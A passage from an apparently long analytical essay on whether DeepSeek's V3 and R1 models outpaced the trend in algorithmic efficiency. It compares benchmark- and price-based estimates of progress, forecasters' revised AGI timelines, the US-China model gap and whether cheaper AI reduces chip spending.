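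Amodei had also predicted that the hardware gap would grow greatly. The evidence from DeepSeek is mixed. The ratio of OpenAI's compute budget to DeepSeek's infrastructure spending seems to have shrunk in 2026, but DeepSeek remains far behind in absolute terms, and money spent on less efficient or rented chips buys less computing.

### What comparison would identify an effect

Measuring the restrictions' effect on efficiency would require knowing how DeepSeek would have developed without them. The closest substitute is to compare similar companies that faced different restrictions. Researchers could measure how fast Chinese developers and developers elsewhere with comparable budgets reduced the compute needed for a fixed capability, then check whether the Chinese group sped up relative to the other after October 2023. Comparing the change in each group's pace, rather than the pace itself,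 would remove the effect of lasting differences in skill.

Several things would make the result hard to interpret. Because of stockpiles and smuggling, the rule affected companies at different times. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so any gains from scarcity would soon spread to the comparison group and make the effect look smaller. Chinese companies may also have gained from distillation, which would make the effect look larger. The leading American laboratories, which are the obvious comparison, don't disclose their training compute.

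Comparing Chinese companies with each other would avoid some of these problems. If scarcity drives efficiency, the companies with the fewest chips in 2022 should have improved their methods the most. DeepSeek is a counterexample, since its parent was among the five Chinese companies with the most chips. But one company isn't enough to test the idea, and wealthier companies can also hire better engineers.

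DeepSeek's next model, V5, may soon help test whether chip restrictions drove the company's efficiency. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that the company plans to train it mainly on Huawei's chips. The hardware would change, but the staff and many of the methods would stay the same. If DeepSeek discloses enough to calculate how many operations V5 needs, and the number is lower than the trend predicts, that would favour the argument from scarcity. A late or expensive V5 would be harder to interpret, because the delay or expense might come from the one-time work of moving to new chips.

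## Testing the answer against later models and measurements

In January 2025, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given quality fell about 2.8-fold a year. Most estimates published since then are higher, and several use data from V3, R1 and the models that overtook them. If progress had been faster all along, V3's low cost needs less explanation than it seemed to at the time.

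### One scale for many benchmarks

A test that separates one year's models is often too easy for the next year's, so no single benchmark can follow progress for long. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, using 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's collection. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

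where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together gives every model a value of C, even if two models never took the same test. GPT-4 gets 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and o1 2.28.

A second equation connects capability to compute:

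C = k × log F + b

F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe gives an estimate of k. Whatever capability compute doesn't explain is b, and the growth of b over time is algorithmic progress. By this method, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

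Most of that uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only 12 models, four each from Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The three families give different values. A small k means extra compute adds little capability, so more of the improvement must come from better methods. Llama 3.1 gives the smallest k and a rate of 20-fold a year. Ho and his co-authors distrusted that result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their other methods gave central estimates from about threefold to 20-fold.

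A rough calculation places V3 on this scale. DeepSeek's tests put V3 close to GPT-4o and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose October 2024 version has a capability of 1.97. Suppose V3 was only as capable as GPT-4o. With the average k of 0.168, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is worth a 2.8-fold increase in compute. V3 also used 6.4 times less compute than GPT-4, so the total gain is about 18-fold in 21 months, or fivefold a year. If V3 was as capable as Sonnet, the rate is nearly tenfold. The table repeats the calculation for each family's k:

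| Models used to find k | k | Trend for the field, per year | V3's rate, if equal to GPT-4o | V3's rate, if equal to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 4.6-fold | 8.0-fold |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 4.8-fold | 9.0-fold |
| Average of all three | 0.168 | 6-fold | 5.0-fold | 9.8-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 6.3-fold | 16-fold |

V3 is on the trend or somewhat ahead of it in the first three rows and behind it in the last. Its annual rate is never more than about twice the trend. Over 21 months, twice the trend rate would give a 3.4-fold saving beyond what the trend predicts. That would be a good result for one laboratory, but it is far below Emanuel's factor of 45.

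R1 is further ahead than V3. It took hardly more compute, and if it was as capable as o1, the same calculation with the average k gives progress of 24-fold a year. Nearly all of the difference comes from the reasoning stage. Moving from V3's capability to o1's is worth 6 to 21 times as much compute, depending on where V3 started. That agrees with Anson Ho and Arden Berg's estimate, listed in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, that the first reasoning models improved efficiency roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

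OpenAI had made the same jump with o1 four months earlier, so R1's lead over the trend mostly reflects a new type of model rather than anything specific to DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such change. Developers had not focused reinforcement learning on that setting.

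### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year

MIRI's December 2025 analysis produced the highest well-known estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress. It combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), the analyst fitted a line through the models that had each set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to the lines the analyst trusted most was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title.

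The analyst checked this against two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B, used a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold fall in training compute per year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers at a similar price per token, so the people who run it pay more, which offsets part of the saving in training.

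The line for a score of 30 starts on 24 December 2024, which matches V3, and the lines for 35 and 40 start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came earlier, but the main analysis left them out because it used only models with fairly reliable compute figures, so DeepSeek's models became the starting points by default. The slopes of these three lines, between 16- and 26-fold a year, measure how fast other developers then reduced the compute needed to reach the same scores, so they can't show whether V3 and R1 needed less compute than earlier models.

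The fitted slopes imply that by September 2025, a developer could match V3's score with about a seventh of its compute, and R1's with about a sixth. V3 also used more compute than was needed to match GPT-4. The line for a score of 20 starts with GPT-4 and falls 8.6-fold a year, reaching about 5 × 10^23 FLOP when V3 came out. V3 used seven times that, though it also scored much higher than 20.

DeepSeek's index score about doubled in the nine months after V3, with almost the same training compute. Judging by the lines they start, V3 scored between 30 and 35 and R1 between 40 and 45. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's. The comparison favors the later models because these compute figures mostly leave out training after the pretraining stage, and the scores come from each model's longest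 reasoning mode.

### The rerun without Llama and Grok

A critic on the forum where the analysis appeared argued that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, produced the steep slopes. Both had a reputation for using enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any line that starts with one of them has to fall steeply as soon as a normally efficient model appears. The critic suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

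When the analyst reran the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but said a drop of a quarter in the average was still large for removing two models. The critic also thought a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was reasonable, if perhaps slightly high.

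The individual lines are also fragile. When the analyst removed one model at a time from each line and refitted it, the slope for a score of 40 ranged from 8.5-fold to about 17,000-fold a year. The upper figure probably comes from removing R1, because the line would then start four weeks later, with Grok 3. If so, R1's efficiency keeps this estimate believable, and a dataset without DeepSeek would have suggested even faster progress.

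Two biases remain after the rerun, and both push the estimate up. Developers of later models have had more time to tune them to the benchmarks in the index. Later models are also more likely to reason at length, which raises scores but isn't counted in training compute. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

### Falling prices for the same score

Researchers know models' prices much better than their training compute, so they have more data for measuring the fall in prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them. This avoids the error of comparing only prices per token, which makes a reasoning model look cheap even if it needs ten times as many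 tokens to answer. Their largest sample, for the science test GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models.

Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate of how much better methods contributed used only open models, which any company may host, on the theory that competition keeps their prices close to cost. Dividing the price decline for these models by the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about threefold a year from better methods.

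This threefold rate is for running models. It is similar to the older estimate for training but doesn't confirm it, because some methods, such as V3's latent attention, mainly make a model cheaper to run. The assumption about competition is also uncertain for the period when DeepSeek set R1's price, because DeepSeek's list price was about 6.5 times its serving cost. If markups on open models shrank later, competition caused part of the threefold fall. The threefold rate is also an average over a wide range. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

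Epoch AI's later, broader measurement shows a faster fall in cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. From 2023, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

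That example works out to more than 80-fold a year, far above the 13-fold average. The average also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so it isn't comparable to a rate for training compute. At 13-fold a year, the market as a whole would take about 15 months to reach a price 27 times lower than o1's, whereas DeepSeek offered R1 at that price after four months.

### Gains that depend on scale

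All these estimates describe progress as a single annual rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* which inventions account for that rate. The 2024 study behind the 2.8-fold figure implied that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, removing the inventions of those years from a modern model should raise its compute requirement by roughly that factor.

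Researchers swapped modern components in small models for older ones, such as the method of encoding word positions or the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but when the researchers made all the changes together, the modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM. The gains overlapped, and those from V3's techniques may overlap too.

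Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a high prediction error and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the two curves to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they got these contributions:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
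| All the scale-independent improvements, including mixtures of experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction. Developers had been following a 2020 rule that put most additional compute into larger models, until DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. The error reduces efficiency only slightly in a small run and more in a large one. Together, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. A 6.5-fold gap to the older estimate remains, and better data could explain some of it.

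The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 compute budgets are about 100,000 times larger than the biggest run. V3's pretraining was another 250 times larger than the budgets at which the extrapolation stops. A slightly better-tuned LSTM could also change the 352-fold figure a great deal. The estimate relies on other papers for the gain from mixtures of experts, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

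If the main result is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a steady increase in training compute. A laboratory that kept training at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold in efficiency from published methods over the decade, less than it gained from better chips, while one whose training compute grew with the field's would have gained thousands-fold from the same methods.

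### Why the reference model changes the rate

When the compute saved by an algorithm depends on scale, the annual rate of progress depends on which baseline model is used. Take a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Compared with an LSTM of equal performance, each new model saves a larger factor of compute than the one before, and the saving grows 63% a year. Compared with a dense Transformer, every model in the same series saves a constant factor of 2, so the rate of progress is zero.

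V3 also gives different rates of progress depending on the comparison model, for a similar reason. A comparison with Llama, a dense model, counts all the savings from V3's mixture-of-experts design, while a comparison with another mixture-of-experts model counts only the savings from DeepSeek's refinements. A company gets the savings from switching to a mixture of experts only once, so even a correctly measured factor between Llama and V3 would not be a rate at which costs keep falling.

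The factor may also differ at other compute budgets. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP and is a fourfold improvement at 10^25. If V3's savings grew with scale in the same way, a university with a small cluster would have gained almost nothing from DeepSeek's paper, while a company with ten times DeepSeek's compute would have gained more than DeepSeek did.

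Davidson concludes that the problem is manageable. He guesses that AI companies compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, in which case the growth of old inventions hardly affects the result. Outsiders can best approximate this by comparing V3 with models of similar size and date. GPT-4 meets the size condition fairly well, since its compute was within a factor of 7 of V3's, and neither of the two large changes in the table falls between them.

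### What the later rates make of V3

Anson Ho, who reviewed most of this evidence in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, estimated algorithmic progress at about tenfold a year across all of training, including the stages after pretraining. His 80% range runs from 2- to 50-fold, and he acknowledged that the estimate is a rough judgement. It draws on the same few datasets as the studies he reviewed, so it isn't separate evidence. One study he cites argues that his own 2024 estimate could be up to nine times too high. A simpler comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, gave 2- to 5-fold a year. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did far better on a test of academic knowledge.

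With GPT-4 as the starting point and the capability scale from above, each rate implies how much compute a model like V3 should have needed in December 2024. The table divides V3's actual compute by that amount, so a figure below 1 means that V3 was cheaper than the trend:

| Assumed fall per year | Where the rate comes from | V3 ÷ trend, if equal to GPT-4o | V3 ÷ trend, if equal to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
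| 2.8-fold | The 2024 study of text prediction | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 6-fold | Combined benchmark scale | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10-fold | Ho's judgement | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 84 | 25 |

V3 was well ahead of the trend only if the old rate, which covers pretraining alone, is right. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold or tenfold a year, V3 was roughly on trend. At MIRI's rates, it used more compute than the trend predicts. This shouldn't count against DeepSeek, because those rates describe the models that reached each score with the least compute, and these are often small models that may have been trained on the outputs of larger ones.

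The later data weaken the case that V3 broke the trend, because estimates of the normal rate of algorithmic progress have gone up. Those higher estimates are also evidence against the view that progress would be slow.

### Pretraining after V3

OpenAI has since published a measurement that doesn't use benchmarks. It shows how well 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' errors, measured as log-perplexity. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

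V3 came out in the middle of the slow stretch. If DeepSeek's methods had given OpenAI a large and immediate gain in pretraining, the curve should have bent in 2025, but it didn't bend until fourteen months after V3. This is only weak evidence against such a gain, because the error also depends on how much compute OpenAI spent, and a company can use a saving to train a cheaper model instead of a better one.

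The later acceleration could also have happened without researchers suddenly finding better methods. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ideas accumulated while the curve was flat, and OpenAI then applied them together, with a much larger budget. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. Separating the effect of the ideas from that of the budget would require knowing the training compute of the 13 models.

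A measure of pretraining also misses what made R1 good. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI's, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149. V3 and R1 are a clearer case because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained network, so by this measure there was no progress between them.

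### Three predictions with dates

Patel and colleagues were right that costs could fall another fivefold by the end of 2025, at least for running models. Gundlach and colleagues measured prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year, which works out to 4.4- to 8.3-fold over eleven months. Patel and colleagues also seem to have been right about training, since MIRI's lines imply a six- to eightfold fall from V3 and R1 by September. Their prediction would be wrong only if it meant the savings from better methods alone in running models, which were measured at about threefold a year.

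Amodei predicted that US companies would soon match DeepSeek's saving. He was probably right, but the companies keep their compute too secret to test this cleanly at the frontier. The clearest case is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its training took about as much compute as GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly a tenth of V3's. OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, in which case this figure understates the total compute needed to produce it.

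Comparisons of larger models point the same way but are harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold reduction over twelve months gives an annual rate of 5^12, or about 240 million, which is a more extreme case of the problem with Llama and V3. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concluded that GPT-5 also took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, because the company had focused on post-training a smaller model. These comparisons don't show that the American companies got their savings from DeepSeek.

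The third prediction came out of the argument over MIRI's analysis. Both sides forecast the least training compute with which any model would reach a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026, one year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had done it with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP:

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
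| The critic | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13-fold |

After a long dispute about method, the two estimates differed by less than a factor of 2. The critic added that the index overstates catch-up progress, and so expected the true rate to be lower than the forecast implied.

The forecast's date has passed, but its result is still open. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests, and the best public model scores 65 on the version in use since late October. Settling the forecast would require the training compute of the small models of summer 2026 and their scores on the 2025 version. The critic's central figure is demanding because a model would have to match V3.2 with about two-fifths of the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. The upper end of the critic's range requires only a fourfold fall in compute. The 13-fold annual fall in prices reported by Epoch AI happens to equal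 the critic's number, but prices can't replace the missing compute figures.

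## How forecasters revised their views

DeepSeek published V3's training compute, but estimating a yearly rate of algorithmic progress from it requires a comparison with an older model. Estimates ranged from 2.8-fold to 300-fold per year, depending on the comparison. Forecasters who already trusted a long-run trend should have revised it only slightly on such evidence.

### A worked update

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before V3 a forecaster believed the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year. Because yearly gains multiply, the calculation uses base-10 logarithms, in which 1.5-fold and 6-fold are equally far from 3-fold. The forecaster's estimate is therefore 0.48, the logarithm of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.15. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 2.1-fold and 4.3-fold a year.

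Then V3 comes out, and a comparison with an older model suggests about 6-fold a year, or roughly 0.80 in logarithms. The comparison with GPT-4 gives such a rate if GPT-4's methods would have needed four times GPT-4's compute to match V3. Nobody knows that factor well, so the observation gets a much larger standard deviation, 0.40. If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best combination weights each by one over the square of its standard deviation:

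(0.48 / 0.15² + 0.80 / 0.40²) ÷ (1 / 0.15² + 1 / 0.40²) ≈ 0.52

Since 10^0.52 is about 3.3, the forecaster should now believe in 3.3-fold a year. The observation was twice the expected rate, but it moved the estimate by only a tenth. A more precise observation would have moved it further:

| Standard deviation of the observation | Two-thirds range | Weight of the observation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
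| 0.40 | 2.5- to 16-fold | 12% | 3.3-fold |
| 0.20 | 4- to 10-fold | 36% | 3.9-fold |
| 0.10 | 5- to 8-fold | 69% | 5.0-fold |

The size of the revision depends just as much on the forecaster's confidence in the old trend. If the forecaster were less confident, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the threefold rate instead of 0.15, even the noisiest observation in the table would raise the estimate to 3.9-fold.

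Forecasters can easily count the same evidence more than once. R1 uses V3's pretrained network, and the fall in Nvidia's shares contained no new information about training. A forecaster who treated V3, R1 and the share price as three independent signs of sixfold progress would estimate 3.8-fold progress instead of 3.3-fold. If V3 became famous because it was so cheap, the forecaster should also lower the sixfold figure before using it.

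Small changes in the rate of algorithmic progress hardly affect when a future capability arrives. Suppose a capability needs a thousand times today's effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, reaching that level takes about 2.6 years. If methods improve 3.3-fold a year, it takes one month less, and even if they improve sixfold, it takes only six or seven months less.

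### The rate and the date of advanced AI

Hardly any forecasters published figures for how V3 and R1 changed their estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. In early 2025, Epoch AI kept its estimate of about threefold a year for pretraining and treated V3 as another example of that trend. Its analysis of R1's training included no new rate. Amodei first published his guess of fourfold in the same essay in which he discussed V3, so it is not evidence of whether V3 changed his mind. Anson Ho's estimate rose from 2.8-fold in 2024 to about tenfold in 2026, but the later figure also covers post-training, and Ho based it on many studies.

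Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are better documented. The best record comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Eli Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published a comparable revision in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

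| Forecast | Before | After | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2027 (January 2025) | 2028 (February 2025) | An argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2032 (December 2024) | 2031 (April 2025) | Results of the project's own forecasting models |
| Greenblatt's chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% (start of 2025) | About 15% (after GPT-5's release) | Steady progress in 2025 instead of a large jump |

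None of the three gave DeepSeek as a reason. Kokotajlo had kept his median at 2027 since late 2022, and he moved it back a year, to 2028, during the weeks when DeepSeek was most in the news. He suspected that his intuitions also reflected "the pretraining slowdown", the disappointing results of larger pretraining runs at the time.

Greenblatt's forecast for automation moved later even though progress sped up. Greenblatt relied on the time horizon measured by the evaluation organization METR, which is the length of software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought it plausible that companies would get much more out of reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching eight-hour tasks by the time GPT-5 came out. Progress was slower than that, so Greenblatt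 lowered the chance of very early automation.

Kokotajlo's AGI median kept moving later, reaching the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved to an earlier date in April 2025, but then moved later, from 2031 to 2035 by November. Kokotajlo then reversed direction in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moving his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Greenblatt also became more optimistic about AI's ability to do software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes this to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, which exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, as did their successors.

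Press reports exaggerated some of these changes. The scenario's date of 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for the main milestones, and it was earlier than their median estimates. The Guardian and other newspapers compared that date with the output of the project's new model, and some also mistook Lifland's settings in that model for Kokotajlo's opinion. A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic on both dates. Compared this way, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in the nine months after the scenario came out.

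Crowd forecasts are less useful for finding DeepSeek's effect. Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same questions, gives the crowd's median forecast for every day, but participants can change their forecasts without giving a reason. A shift in late January 2025 could therefore have come from R1 or from other AI news that winter.

### What else happened that winter

The most important other news was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced less than a week before DeepSeek released V3. OpenAI reported test results for it far above those of earlier models. People who changed their minds over the New Year had usually heard about both models.

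*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports how 421 people expected AI to develop during 2025. The education project AI Digest ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so the organizers could compare answers from before and after the o3 announcement. The later answers were generally more optimistic about AI's abilities. The clearest case was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score had been 2%, and o3's 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

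V3 was available for most of the period after OpenAI announced o3, so comparing responses from before and after the announcement combines the effects of both models. For FrontierMath, o3 is the obvious explanation for the difference, because OpenAI had reported its score on that test. The early and late respondents were also different people, who may have held different views all along. The survey closed on the day DeepSeek released R1, so it can't show any reaction to that model.

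People's own accounts also mix these causes together. Tomas Pueyo, in *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, credits o3, DeepSeek and other recent developments with bringing AGI closer, without saying how much each contributed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wave of excitement about reasoning models in general that faded during 2025. R1 was part of that wave, but o1 and o3 had started it. R1 was informative about the date of AGI mainly for people who had doubted that other companies could reproduce o1's method.

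### The lag of Chinese and open models

DeepSeek seems to have changed people's views of China's position in AI more than their views of the field as a whole. ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025* (2026) reports that the company proved Chinese developers were not as far behind as some in the industry had believed. This implies that some people revised their views, but the article names nobody who had previously estimated the gap in months.

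Most of the written forecasts date from after R1. *AI 2027* predicted that China would stay three to six months behind until 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defended the forecast with an argument about computing power. The project estimated that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%. It expected only a short lag because the American chips belong to many competing companies, while China might gather most of its own into one national effort. It also thought that algorithmic secrets leak so easily that neither side can keep a large advantage in methods.

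Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster checked this prediction in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A combined benchmark score put China about four months behind, close to the six months the scenario gave for mid-2026. They suspected the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already existed, which they doubted. The expected national effort had apparently not happened, so the forecast may have been about right even though one of its main assumptions was wrong.

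In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim predicted that China would probably equal American models during 2025. He called the Chinese advances predictable, because export controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry, and he did not present his forecast as a change of mind. He expected the US to still have about ten times China's computing capacity, so it could run about ten times as many AI systems doing useful work.

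Chinese models do not seem to have reached parity with US models by the predicted date. In 2026, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* still put the best Chinese models several months or more behind. A May 2025 forecast from Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence, was more accurate. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put the lag at three to six months and said China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030, which can't be checked yet.

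Several of these estimates combine two lags: Chinese models behind American ones, and open models behind closed ones. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, for example, compares open Chinese models with closed American ones and cites estimates from three to seven months. Some of that lag may be due to the models being open rather than Chinese. Forecasters who learned from V3 that a company would give away a model near the frontier had reason to expect a shorter lag for open models, even if their views about China stayed the same.

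### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

In January 2025, investors feared that a laboratory needing a tenth of the compute would buy a tenth of the chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently sometimes raises its total consumption because each use becomes cheaper.

Epoch AI also expected spending to rise but thought the analogy was weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, but the effect varies in other markets. Efficiency has often increased water consumption, for instance, while more fuel-efficient cars have mostly just saved their owners money.

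What matters is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers replace other things, including human labour, with AI when AI gets cheaper. In the simplest textbook model, if the price of AI falls by a factor of k, spending on AI relative to everything else changes by a factor of

k^(σ − 1),

where σ is the elasticity. If the price halves and σ is 1.5, relative spending rises by 41%. If σ is 0.5, it falls by 29%. The investors and Epoch AI were in effect disagreeing about whether σ is below or above 1.

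The history of computing supports each side in different periods. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that demand may have become saturated, since a second mobile phone is of little use to someone who can only use one at a time.

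Epoch AI gave two reasons why efficiency gains had not yet reached the point of reducing spending on computing. Better methods make a large training run more attractive, because the same money buys a better model. They also make AI services cheap enough for new uses, especially where AI can do a worker's job. Epoch AI expected V3's main techniques, such as latent attention and the new load balancing, to keep working in much larger training runs, though DeepSeek had not tested this. If they did, the leading laboratories would have a reason to carry out such runs. Epoch AI agreed with the investors that efficiency would eventually reduce spending if AI stalled at the level of existing chatbots. If AI could do all human work, however, companies might spend as much on computing as they now spend on wages. In the US, wages make up about 60% of GDP and computing hardware 0.6%, so spending could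 rise a hundredfold even without economic growth.

*AI progress is about to speed up*, Epoch AI's 2025 technical forecast, also assumed that the next generation of models would take more compute to train, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP each, or some 90 times as much as V3's pretraining.

Spending did go up. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. That is an average of more than $160 billion each, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. Kyle Chan made the same comparison in written testimony for a congressional hearing on 16 April 2026, when the $650 billion was still a plan. The $650 billion covers buildings and other equipment as well as chips. In China, Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. DeepSeek, known for its efficiency gains, reportedly spent about nine times as much on infrastructure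 in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

So far, the investors have been wrong about the direction of spending. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because nobody can observe what companies would have spent without it. They might have bought even more chips to get the same results with worse methods. Demand also grew because models became capable of more kinds of work, companies competed for the lead, and the revenue of the large AI start-ups multiplied. Epoch AI's historical evidence has the same weakness. Spending on AI computing grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, so any savings were smaller than the other forces pushing spending up, but the improvements weren't necessarily one of those forces.

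The 13-fold annual fall in prices that Epoch AI measured is no better as proof of a strong price effect, because customers were also getting models that could do things no earlier model could. A cleaner test would measure how much more people use an unchanged model after a price cut. In leaked remarks, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said he thought customers would have bought about as much of one model at twice its reduced price, which counts against a strong effect. But that is one seller's impression of one product, and it offers little evidence about training, where Epoch AI's argument is stronger.

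### How the forecasts turned out

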